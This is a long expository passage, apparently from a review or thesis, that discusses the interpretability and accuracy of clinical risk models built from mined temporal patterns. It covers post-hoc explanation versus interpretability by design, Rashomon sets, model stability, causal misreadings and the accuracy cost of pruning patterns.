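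Later papers use the same three terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to how a model calculates its output from its input, whereas Lipton applies it to training.

### Patterns, sets and models

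A model built from mined patterns can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. The levels are the single pattern, the set of patterns, and the learner that combines them.

A single pattern is easy to read if it is short, uses cut points that clinicians know and has a clear temporal relation. Even specialists can misstate the temporal relation. In *Using the Diagnostic Odds Ratio to Select Patterns*, Casanova, Campos and colleagues (2022) mined five days of records from patients with severe burns. In one pattern, very high urine output is followed by low fluid intake, low intake again and very high output again, each on a later day than the one before. Their English version places the low intake on "the next 2 days", but the symbol between the items means only "later". The team's next paper, *Surprising and novel multivariate sequential patterns using odds ratio for temporal evolution*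 (Casanova, Campos and colleagues, 2024), notes that the days need not be consecutive, so a patient with these readings on days 1, 2, 4 and 5 also has the pattern.

The 2024 paper also lists two sets of cut points for blood pH. One, from an expert, follows clinical reference ranges, with 7.35 to 7.45 as normal and separate bands for mild, moderate and severe disturbances. The other, from an algorithm, has cut points at 7.277, 7.290, 7.367 and 7.398. One of the algorithm's states is 0.013 wide, and another covers everything from 7.398 upward, so a normal pH of 7.40 gets the same label as a severe alkalosis of 7.65. Casanova and colleagues report that clinicians prefer the expert's version.

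A set of patterns is harder to read if it has more patterns, more items in total or more overlap between patterns. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a list of more than about ten rules can be daunting. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. It isn't obvious whether a pattern or an item should count as one thing, though. The smallest rule set that the 2022 burn study recommends has 5 patterns with 20 items in total, which is within the limit if a clinician takes in each pattern as a unit and well over it if every item counts.

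Overlap matters because a longer pattern can reverse the meaning of a shorter one inside it. In the burn data, 15% of the 279 patients with a normal pH on three days died, but the rate was 46% among the 24 of them who then had a very high fluid balance. A clinician who reads only "normal pH on three days" would underestimate the risk for these 24.

The learner then determines how much of this a person can use. In an ordered rule list, the fourth rule applies only to patients who didn't fit the first three, so it is misleading on its own. A decision tree can contain 1,023 questions and still classify each patient after ten, so a doctor can follow one patient's path without understanding the whole tree. Lipton allows for this by suggesting two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed to make a single prediction.

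### Hard cases

The levels come apart in practice:

| Case | Single pattern | Set | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five short patterns with clinical cut points, in a rule set | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| 5,000 such patterns in a random forest | Readable | Too large | Opaque |
| One short rule with an algorithm's cut points | Unfamiliar states | Readable | Easy to apply |
| "Min(EtCO2) where Calcium > 8.075", one of ten features in a logistic regression | Clear wording, unclear meaning | Readable | Readable |
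| "Staff ordered a lactate test", in the same regression | Clear, but about staff behaviour | Readable | Readable |

Tracing one patient's prediction through a random forest with 500 trees and ten questions per path means answering 5,000 questions. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a very large number of simple rules makes a decision impossible to work out by thought alone, so the forest fails on simulatability. It also fails on decomposability, because the average of 500 trees has no intuitive explanation, even though the inputs have meanings.

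The short rule with unfamiliar cut points is a problem for the view that simulatability includes decomposability. Anyone can apply "if pH is between 7.277 and 7.290 on one day and above 7.398 on a later day, predict survival", but nobody can say what the two states mean clinically. Under Lipton's definitions, the rule is simulatable but only partly decomposable, which seems the better description. An easy way to make it more decomposable would be to move the cut points to the nearest clinical ones and check how much accuracy changes.

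The feature "Min(EtCO2) where Calcium > 8.075", from a study of sepsis, is the lowest carbon dioxide level at the end of a breath (EtCO2) while blood calcium is above 8.075. Suppose a patient has EtCO2 readings of 34, 27 and 31 mmHg, with calcium at 8.4, 7.9 and 8.2. The feature equals 31, because the calcium condition excludes the 27. A clinician can compute this in seconds, but there is no obvious physiological reason why a low calcium result should exclude the lowest EtCO2 reading. Lipton's decomposability criterion rules out some models with "highly engineered" features, and this looks like such a feature. It may still predict well, perhaps because calcium is a proxy for something else about the patient.

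"Staff ordered a lactate test" has the opposite problem. Its meaning is obvious, but it reflects a doctor's suspicion as much as the patient's condition. If a hospital starts to test lactate in everyone, the feature becomes 1 for all patients and no longer distinguishes between them, although its wording stays the same. *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models* (Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018) warns that models based on health records may depend on how different groups seek care. In the paper's prediction task, models based on electrocardiograms could be more stable across patient groups than models based on records. A feature like the lactate order can be acceptable if its users know what it measures, which a readable name doesn't guarantee.

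### Interpretable by design or explained afterward

Researchers who want to keep the random forest can add a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after training. SHAP, for example, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should instead rely on models that are interpretable by design, mainly because a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. With explanations that are right 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong and the reader can't tell which.

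An explanation can reproduce every prediction and still give the wrong reasons, even when the model's inputs are readable. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation could wrongly attribute a prediction to the person being black. In a hospital, a random forest might flag a patient because staff ordered a lactate test, while the explanation attributes the flag to low blood pressure, which is common in patients who get that test.

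Rudin also objects that, in practice, developers have to debug both the model and the explanation, and that a user who knows something that isn't in the database can't tell how far to adjust a black box's estimate. She calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy.

Some critics question whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Science often progresses through simplifications, so an imperfect explanation can still suggest a hypothesis about a disease that researchers then test. Oh accepts that post-hoc methods have serious faults, including that SHAP can provably do no better than random guessing at inferring a neural network's behaviour. The defence works for research, where someone checks the hypothesis afterward, but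 it is much weaker for a doctor who must decide immediately whether to believe an alert.

Others say reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, provided trials show a benefit, and the philosopher Alex London would judge models the same way. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, replies that a model's performance transfers less well to new settings than a drug's effect does. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images ungradable.

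Grote supports interpretability by design but doubts Rudin's strongest version of it. He distinguishes strong interpretability, meaning simple models such as regressions and small trees, from a moderate kind that adds interpretable parts to deep learning. He thinks the strong kind may not be feasible where deep learning performs exceptionally well. But most of his examples are medical images, and Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. He also notes that the case against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is empirical, so new results could overturn it. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) also favours interpretability by design but acknowledges that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex data.

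There is also little evidence from practice. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) reports the objection that hospitals had rarely used models that were both accurate and interpretable, so nobody had shown that they help. In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues prefer models that are interpretable by design because post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the model, but they too find that evidence of practical usefulness is lacking.

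Rudin's argument about faithfulness seems right, but it supports a short list of patterns in a small model, not a forest of 5,000 patterns. Even if each pattern is readable, the forest needs a post-hoc explanation as much as a neural network does.

### How researchers have measured readability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three ways to evaluate interpretability. An application-grounded test gives real users their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. A human-grounded test gives people, often without expertise, a simpler task. They might use a rule set and a patient's data to work out the model's prediction, or say what would have to change to reverse it. A functionally-grounded test uses a proxy, such as the number of rules, instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate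 once human studies have validated them.

Pattern-mining studies mostly use proxies for transparency. In 2022, Casanova and colleagues counted patterns, total items and items per pattern, and left a manual review by clinicians for later. These counts are useful for comparing two rule sets of the same kind, but they can't show whether five patterns of four items are easier to understand than 20 separate measurements, because both contain 20 items.

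In 2024 the same group asked two clinicians to rate patterns from 1 to 5 for surprise and clinical relevance. Relevance averaged 4.8, but nobody tested whether the clinicians had understood the patterns correctly. Such ratings would not reveal errors like the misreading of "later" as "the next 2 days".

Human-grounded studies have tested understanding more directly, usually with people who aren't doctors:

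- *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability as the share of correct answers about a formula's output. For decomposability, it asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes.
- In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students used rule models to make predictions from credit-card data. With the most compact rule set they needed less than half the time they took with two of the others. Accuracy was lowest for an ordered "else-if" list, perhaps because the order made it harder to follow.
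- *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that longer explanations took more time and satisfied people less, but had much less effect on accuracy. New concepts slowed people down most.

A developer could shorten a list of mined patterns by giving "low pressure overlaps high creatinine" its own name, such as "pressure-kidney episode", but the shorter list can be harder to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) set out the hypothesis that naming a recurring clause would save time, but in the 2018 experiments naming clauses made people slower.

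People may also prefer explanations that are harder to process. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz and Kliegr (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers and argue that longer rules can be more convincing than short ones. Asking clinicians which of two models they find more plausible is therefore a poor test of which one they understand.

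Of the four studies from 2026 that involved clinicians, the two with the most realistic tasks compared clinicians' judgments with and without a tool. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics assessed real patients from their records over time. The ten cases per specialty included some that the model had got wrong, so the study can show whether clinicians follow its mistakes. In *Cerebra* (2026), each clinician judged the dementia risk of 40 patients, 20 of them with a dashboard that showed a risk score, risk factors and evidence. Neither comparison can separate the benefit of a readable explanation from that of the risk score itself, because neither included a third group who saw only the score.

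The other two studies were smaller. *INSIGHTS* (2026) reports interviews with three intensive care clinicians about example-based summaries of a heart-rate model. For *TRIAGE* (2026), two clinicians read 120 written rationales for risk predictions. The researchers then used language models to judge 1,000 cases, but changed the scoring guide because the models barely distinguished between methods with the one the clinicians had used. They describe the result as a proxy that can't replace experts. None of the four studies asked clinicians to read mined temporal patterns.

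Most papers that claim interpretability don't test the claim on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) included such a test. The search covered titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. Some authors argued that their model was explainable by design and therefore needed no test. Of the 128 papers with a test, 13 didn't report the number of participants and several relied on two or three experts. The count covers all fields, but *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) also found several studies of clinical tables and time series that didn't assess their explanations in any way.

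### Stability and causation

A pattern that everyone understands may still disappear from the model when researchers train it on other patients. Consider the patterns "low pressure overlaps high creatinine" and "low pressure, then high creatinine". Every patient with the overlap also has the sequence, and suppose that few have the sequence alone. Three logistic regressions could then give almost the same predictions:

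| | Coefficient for overlap | Coefficient for sequence | Sum for a patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Model C | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

The models disagree only about the few patients who have the sequence without the overlap, so their AUROCs would be nearly equal. Yet a clinician would conclude from model A that only the overlap matters, from model B that only the order matters, and from model C that low pressure followed by high creatinine is protective. A small change in the training sample can change which of these models training produces.

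*Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'* (Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps, 2022) compared the variables selected by over 450 models for nine outcomes, such as stroke and appendicitis, on seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan. All were LASSO logistic regressions, which penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients so that most become zero. The selected variables differed widely between models for the same outcome. The most important variables were somewhat more consistent, and differences among them came mostly from the choice of database. Some variables raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in another. The inputs were age, sex and the presence of diagnoses and drugs. Mined patterns could well be less stable than these inputs, since they contain one another.

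Riley (2023) explains that small samples make the problem worse because estimates vary more from sample to sample. The burn pattern with high urine output and low intake occurred in ten patients, all of whom died.

Black-box models are unstable too. In *Instability in clinical risk prediction models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues trained the same deep network repeatedly on the same data and got significantly different results for individual patients. *Stabilized Sparse Ordinal Regression for Medical Risk Stratification* (2014) gives the example of random forests, whose trees can change greatly between samples while the predictions hardly change. A readable model needs stable patterns as well as stable predictions, because clinicians draw conclusions from both.

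Those conclusions are often causal, and temporal patterns encourage this because they show the order of events. A very high fluid balance may precede death because the fluid did harm or because the sickest patients needed the most fluid, and the pattern is the same in both cases. The clinicians in the 2024 burn study suggested that such variables could become treatment targets, but only after someone proves a causal effect.

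Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, but it arose because doctors treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care urgently, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that lowered their risk. A feature's coefficient also depends on which other features the model includes. For example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since people in these groups are both more vulnerable to flu and more likely to get the vaccine.

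The problem is widespread in clinical data. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models use data in which some patients have already received the treatment the model is supposed to guide. A readable model makes an odd result like the one for asthma easier to notice, but only a clinician who knows how the hospital treats asthma can work out what caused it.

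## Why can readable features lose accuracy, and why can they gain it?

The argument that readable features lose accuracy starts from the fact that software computes every feature from the patient's record, so the features contain nothing about the patient that the record lacks. Any rule g that turns the features φ(x) into a risk also gives a way to predict risk from the record x, which is to compute the features and then apply g. The predictors that work from the record therefore include every predictor that works from the features, so the best record-based predictor must be at least as accurate as the best feature-based one.

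Readable features lose accuracy only if they merge patients whose risks differ. Suppose two equally large groups of patients both have the pattern "low pressure overlaps high creatinine", but pressure fell to 60 mmHg in one group and to 42 in the other. If 10% of the first group die and 40% of the second, a model that receives only the pattern can do no better than assign every patient a 25% risk. If both groups died at the same rate, merging them would not reduce accuracy.

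This reasoning is sound, but it compares the best possible predictors. A real model is trained on a limited number of patients and is usually less accurate than the best possible one.

### Approximation and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a constraint on learning. H is the set of all models a learner can choose from, and H_I is the subset that someone judges interpretable. They split the error rate R(h) of a trained model h into two parts:

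R(h) = R\*(H) + [R(h) − R\*(H)]

R\*(H), called the approximation error here, is the lowest error rate that any model in H could reach. It includes errors that no model can avoid because the outcome is partly random. The term in brackets is the estimation error, which is how much worse the trained model is than the best model in its set. Moving from H to H_I can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error. Accuracy improves if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

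The standard upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of training patients and C is the capacity of the set of models, a measure of how many different outcome patterns they can fit. In an invented example, the best readable model has an error rate of 20% and the best black-box model 18%. The estimation error is 40%/√n for the readable model and 160%/√n for the black box, as if the black box had 16 times the capacity.

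| Training patients | Model | Lowest possible error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Readable | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 400 | Black-box | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 40,000 | Readable | 20% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| 40,000 | Black-box | 18% | 0.8% | 18.8% |

The readable model scores 4 percentage points higher than the black-box model in the small cohort and 1.4 points lower in the large one. The two score the same at 3,600 patients. However large the cohort, the readable model never scores more than 2 points lower, which is the difference between the best models of each kind.

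*Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors* (Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues, 2016) reports such reversals in real data. The researchers trained models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on English general practice records and tested them on 110,934 Scottish patients. They measured accuracy with the c-index, the counterpart of AUROC for the time until an event. With 25 events in the training sample, models that grouped age into ten-year bands averaged 0.769, and those with five-year bands averaged 0.748. With 2,000 events, the five-year bands scored higher (0.811 against 0.805). Flexible curves also scored lower than straight lines with 25 events (0.771 against 0.792) and very slightly higher with 2,000.

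Black-box models can need far more patients than regression. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) ran simulations based on three groups of patients with cancer or head injuries. Logistic regression reached a stable AUROC at about 20 to 50 events per variable, while random forests, neural networks and support vector machines could need over ten times as many. With ten variables and a 10% death rate, logistic regression would need 2,000 to 5,000 patients and the others perhaps tens of thousands. The simulations mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might reduce the difference. But many clinical cohorts are much smaller. According to *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, the median model was trained on 647 people, with 195 events.

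The size of the feature set matters here, not its readability. At 20 events per variable, the 401-feature regression from the Boston ICU study would need 8,020 deaths, although penalising large coefficients lowers the requirement. Pattern mining can produce more features than the record has values. Five variables with seven readings each give 35 numbers, but these can form hundreds of thousands of three-interval patterns. A readable model built from these patterns could have both kinds of error, because it has lost the exact values and has too many features for the number of patients.

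### Where features lose information

Cut points are the best-studied source of loss. Collins and colleagues also predicted hip fractures in women, with age and body mass index as the continuous variables. With 2,000 events in the training sample, the results on Scottish patients were:

| Treatment of continuous variables | c-index |
|---|---|
| Kept as numbers | 0.888 |
| Five equal groups | 0.875 |
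| Three equal groups | 0.839 |
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.786 |
| Two groups, split where outcomes differed most | 0.772 |

Even with only 25 events, the median split scored much lower (0.765 against 0.868). This is because a split needs one coefficient per variable, just as a straight line does, so it discards detail without making the model any simpler. Five groups need four coefficients, so they discard some detail and also make the model more complex. The poor result in the last row is a reason for caution about methods that choose cut points by outcome, although TD4C usually makes more than one cut. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* equates splitting a variable in two with discarding a third of the data.

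Time windows lose information in a different way. In *Longitudinal Risk Prediction of Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetic Patients* (2020), Song, Waitman and colleagues predicted kidney disease in 14,039 people with diabetes. They point out that if a feature records only the latest creatinine result, one from last month counts the same as one from a year ago. Keeping a separate column for each year preserves the timing but multiplies the number of columns. Their data had about 6,600 usable features, so four yearly windows would produce over 26,000 columns, more than the number of patients.

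Features that summarise one variable at a time also lose interactions between variables. Suppose sedation alone or low blood pressure alone leaves a patient's risk at 10%, but the two together raise it to 40%. A logistic regression with one column for each can't reproduce this, because it multiplies the odds by a fixed amount for each column. Adding a third column for "low blood pressure during sedation" solves the problem, but a person or an algorithm must first identify the interaction.

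A summary can miss the shape of a signal too. A heart rate that alternates between 70 and 110 every minute has the same hourly mean as a steady 90. Adding the standard deviation would separate these two signals, but it wouldn't distinguish the alternating one from half an hour at 70 followed by half an hour at 110.

Researchers lose rare patterns when they set a minimum support, the share of patients who must have a pattern for it to be kept. Song and colleagues removed 15,707 of their 22,331 features because fewer than 1% of patients had them. Each rare feature can affect only a few predictions. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients die, a pattern found in 50 patients, 40 of whom die, covers 4% of the deaths. But a hospital sees many rare conditions, so the losses in accuracy could add up.

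Black-box models have some of these problems too, because their "raw" input has usually been processed. Yoosoofsah (2024), in *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care*, used the last six hours of data from 4,701 patients to predict which of them would do badly after their breathing tube was removed. Converting measurements taken at different rates to a single rate created many artificial values. Two neural networks for sequences (one of them an LSTM) and boosted trees all reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, and Yoosoofsah blames the artificial values for limiting all three.

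### What readable features add

Readable features contain nothing about the patient beyond the record, so any gain in accuracy must come from another source, such as medical knowledge that the training data has too few patients to supply. For example, doctors know that blood pH is dangerous on either side of its normal range. A network would have to learn this from the deaths in its training data, but a feature with three states (low, normal and high) includes it from the start. A split into two groups would hide the pattern because, as *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* notes, two groups can never reveal a non-linear relationship. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a case study from a coronary care unit, defends clinical thresholds on similar grounds. When events are few, a model that keeps exact values may need assumptions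 about the shape of each relationship that the data can't support. Evidence from Collins and colleagues suggests that this argument holds better for well-chosen clinical thresholds than for a split at the median.

Readable features can also gain accuracy by smoothing out noise. If a single pressure reading has a random error of 8 mmHg, the mean of 16 independent readings has an error of 8/√16, or 2 mmHg. Abstraction rules that ignore small changes have a similar effect, but they can make noise worse near a cut point. If the cut point is 65 mmHg, for example, readings of 64 and 66 mmHg get different labels.

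Readable features also work well with irregular records. In Song and colleagues' data, laboratory observations were 107 days apart on average, with a within-patient standard deviation of 122 days. A network that requires equal time steps would need many filled-in values, but software can calculate a slope, a duration or the time since the last test from the available readings.

Simple features can be informative. In *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions*, Valko and Hauskrecht predicted which tests and drugs doctors would order for 4,486 heart surgery patients over the next 24 hours. The last test's result and the time since that test were among the best predictors, and trends mattered less. For glucose test orders, the best single feature gave an AUROC of 0.875 and thirty features gave 0.877. But for orders of the contrast agent iodixanol, AUROC rose from 0.696 with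 one feature to 0.880 with three. Orders often follow a routine, so they are probably easier to predict from simple features than deaths are.

Finally, readable models can gain accuracy because people can see what needs correcting. In Rudin's work on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods were no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the regression models, and their comments helped the team fix the data and redefine the problem. Rudin credits this process with improving overall accuracy, a gain that a comparison on a fixed dataset would not detect.

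### The many-good-models argument

Many different models can be almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best model's. If the best model is wrong for 15% of the training patients and θ is 1 percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong for at most 16%. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably includes a readable model.

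Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) turn this into a theorem in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The theorem assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. A larger Rashomon set then has room for more separate regions, each containing at least one simple model. They also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are accurate, 526 draws are enough for their accuracy guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If 0.1% are accurate, it takes 5,156 draws.

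In practice, readable models aren't a random draw, and their number depends on how strictly "readable" is defined. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), the number of possible models below a complexity limit grows exponentially with the limit. Halving the maximum length of a rule list could therefore remove far more than half the candidates.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues explain why the Rashomon set, the models that perform almost as well as the best one, should be large in medicine. Many medical outcomes are partly random. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of the error for a single patient rises from 0.09 to 0.19. This makes results on the training data a less reliable guide to results on new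 patients. Analysts notice the overfitting and switch to a simpler set of models, in which a larger share are close to the best. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees.

The main worked example, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compares seven learners on a credit-scoring dataset with 23 features. The AUROCs ranged from 0.757 for a random forest to 0.806 for an interpretable additive model, with an eight-layer neural network at 0.792. A decision tree with seven end points was about as accurate as the best black boxes. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports a clinical parallel, in which five techniques performed similarly for deep vein thrombosis but gave individual patients very different risk estimates.

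*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb based on this idea: if many kinds of learner perform alike, a simple accurate model probably exists. This argument supports simple learners much more strongly than readable temporal features. All seven credit models received the same 23 features, so a tie between them suggests that the complex learners were unnecessary, but it isn't evidence that the features kept everything useful in the original records. Yoosoofsah's three models also tied, apparently because poor preprocessing limited all of them.

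### What the formal results assume

Dziugaite and colleagues treat the many-good-models argument as the case in which the extra approximation error is small compared with the reduction in estimation error. Similarly, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) limits the trade-off to cases where no accurate model is interpretable. The disagreement is about how often such cases occur, which the theorems can't settle. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody can check whether the truly accurate models include a simple one, because that depends on the error rate in the whole population.

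Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy outcomes and to simple models that can approximate the complex ones. These simple models include additive models with curves and carefully optimised trees, as well as linear models. In image recognition, the label is almost certain given the picture, and complex networks dominate. The theory of Dziugaite and colleagues allows for a similar exception. If the best complex model makes almost no errors, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/n instead of √(C/n). Ignoring constants, that error is 0.01 with a capacity (C) of 100 and 10,000 patients (n). A readable set with a quarter of the capacity but a substantial error rate would still have an estimation error of √(25/10,000), or 0.05. Some clinical tasks, such as identifying a heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram, are close to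 image recognition, while others, such as predicting death next month, are very noisy.

A readable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a set of three rules, each a list of conditions joined by "and". No efficient algorithm can always find an accurate set of this form unless RP = NP, an unproven equality in complexity theory. Rewriting the three rules as one long list of "or" conditions makes learning easy, but with 30 yes-or-no features the algorithm must consider 60³ = 216,000 possible conditions, and the result may be unreadable. This is a worst case, however, and Rudin reports that current software finds accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

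For mined patterns, the most restrictive assumption Dziugaite and colleagues make is that the interpretable set doesn't depend on the training data. Pattern mining violates this assumption because the same patients determine both the patterns and their coefficients. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case as an open problem, so their results are only a rough guide to it.

### When the gap should be large

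If these arguments are right, the advantage of black-box models should grow with the number of training patients and then level off. It should also grow with the sampling rate. A mean, a slope and a last value capture most of a creatinine curve with seven readings, but not most of an electrocardiogram sampled 250 times a second, which produces 64.8 million readings in three days. The advantage should also be larger when risk depends on complex shapes or long chains of events than when it depends on how high a value was and for how long. In small cohorts with infrequent measurements and noisy outcomes, the readable model should be about as accurate as the black-box model, or more accurate.

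*OncoTraj* (2026), a lung cancer benchmark with 570 training patients, fits the last prediction. On one task, three conventional models had errors of 252 to 266 days, compared with 281 for an LSTM and about 373 for a transformer. The paper attributes the gap mainly to sparse data, since most patients had only one tissue sample. But the cohort was also small, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of sparse sampling from that of cohort size.

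*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) found diminishing returns from more complex models across published studies, with typical scores of 0.78–0.80 for logistic regression, 0.83–0.87 for boosted trees and 0.84–0.88 for neural networks. The studies also differed in diseases, features and sample sizes.

A better test changes one factor at a time. *Comprehensive Benchmarking of Machine Learning Methods for Risk Prediction Modelling* (2025) tested cohort size by training models on random subsets of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. For cardiovascular disease, deep learning scored second-lowest with 5,000 people and narrowed the gap as the sample grew, though linear models generally still did well on the full dataset. A similar test of sampling rate would reduce the same patients' records from one reading per minute to one per hour and retrain both kinds of model.

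## When does pruning patterns cost accuracy?

Pattern mining can produce hundreds of thousands of patterns from a few hundred patients. That is too many for a person to read or a learner to weigh reliably, so researchers discard most of them. Some pruning only speeds up the search and leaves the final set of patterns unchanged, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Researchers also prune to remove redundant patterns or to get a list short enough to read. Pruning for either of these reasons changes the learner's input, so it can raise or lower the model's accuracy.

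### Pruning for speed

A minimum support threshold can reduce accuracy because it excludes rarer patterns from the learner's input. Once the threshold is set, the search can stop extending any pattern that falls below it without reducing accuracy further, because the extensions would fall below it too.

Algorithms can also skip patterns that no record could contain. *A Temporal Pattern Mining Approach for Classifying Electronic Health Record Data* (Batal, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2012) uses only two relations between intervals, "before" and "co-occurs". Adding an earlier state to a pattern of four states means specifying its relation to each of the four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. But if the new state ends before one of the others begins, it must also end before any that begin later. In order of start time, the relations must therefore be a run of "co-occurs" followed by a run of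 "before", which leaves five possible combinations. The other eleven have zero support, so skipping them doesn't affect accuracy. Two states of the same variable can't co-occur, which often rules out some of the remaining five.

In their later work on event detection, Batal and colleagues search for patterns that raise the probability of a disease, extending each pattern backward in time. They use two shortcuts to reduce the search. If every patient with a pattern already has the disease, they can safely stop extending it, because no extension can raise the probability further. They also stop extending any pattern whose patients have a lower risk than average, which is riskier because it assumes that the extensions will be low-risk too.

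The burn data show how that assumption can fail. Patients with a normal pH on three days died less often than average, but those who then had a very high fluid balance died much more often. An algorithm that built patterns forward in time and used the same shortcut would have stopped at the normal pH and missed the high-risk pattern that adds the fluid balance.

### Removing redundant patterns

Suppose 10% of patients have chronic kidney disease, and the rate is 40% among those with high creatinine. If the rate is also 40% among patients who had normal cholesterol before high creatinine, the cholesterol result adds no predictive information. A test that compares the disease rate for each pattern with the overall rate would still score both patterns highly. Batal and colleagues call the longer pattern spurious. With dozens of variables, many such patterns can displace other useful ones from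 a short list.

They keep only minimal predictive patterns, which must predict the outcome better than the simpler patterns inside them. They score each pattern by the probability, given the data, that patients with it have a higher risk than the rest of a comparison group. Before seeing the data, they treat higher, equal and lower risk as equally likely. A pattern must score at least 0.95 when the comparison group is all patients. It must also score at least 0.95 among the patients who have each shorter pattern formed by removing its earliest states. The cholesterol pattern passes the first test but fails the second.

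They also keep only recent temporal patterns. The last state in each pattern must be the latest one recorded for its variable or end close to the prediction time, and the gaps between consecutive states must be short. The maximum gap was six months for outpatients with diabetes and two days for patients recovering from heart surgery.

Batal and colleagues measured what pruning to 50 patterns costs. Eight of their tasks were to detect a first diagnosis, such as kidney or eye disease, in people with diabetes. The ninth was to detect suspected heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), a dangerous fall in platelets caused by the drug heparin, in 440 heart surgery patients. Each set of features went into a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, gives every pattern a weight. These are the AUROCs, with the eight diabetes tasks averaged in the first column:

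| Features | Diabetes, mean | Kidney disease only | HIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest state of each variable | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| All frequent patterns | 0.780 | 0.850 | 0.909 |
| Top 50 of these by information gain | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.878 |
| All frequent recent patterns | 0.786 | 0.863 | 0.920 |
| Top 50 recent patterns by information gain | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.886 |
| Top 50 minimal predictive recent patterns | 0.773 | 0.844 | 0.916 |

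Three models with 50 patterns each lost very different amounts of accuracy. Ranking all frequent patterns individually and keeping the top 50 lowered accuracy by nearly 0.04 on average in the diabetes tasks, leaving the model less accurate than one that used only the latest states. The same method lowered accuracy by 0.116 for kidney disease, probably because near-copies of a few strong patterns filled the list. Keeping 50 minimal predictive patterns lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 compared with using all recent patterns. Accuracy fell on seven of the eight tasks, significantly on five, and rose on one.

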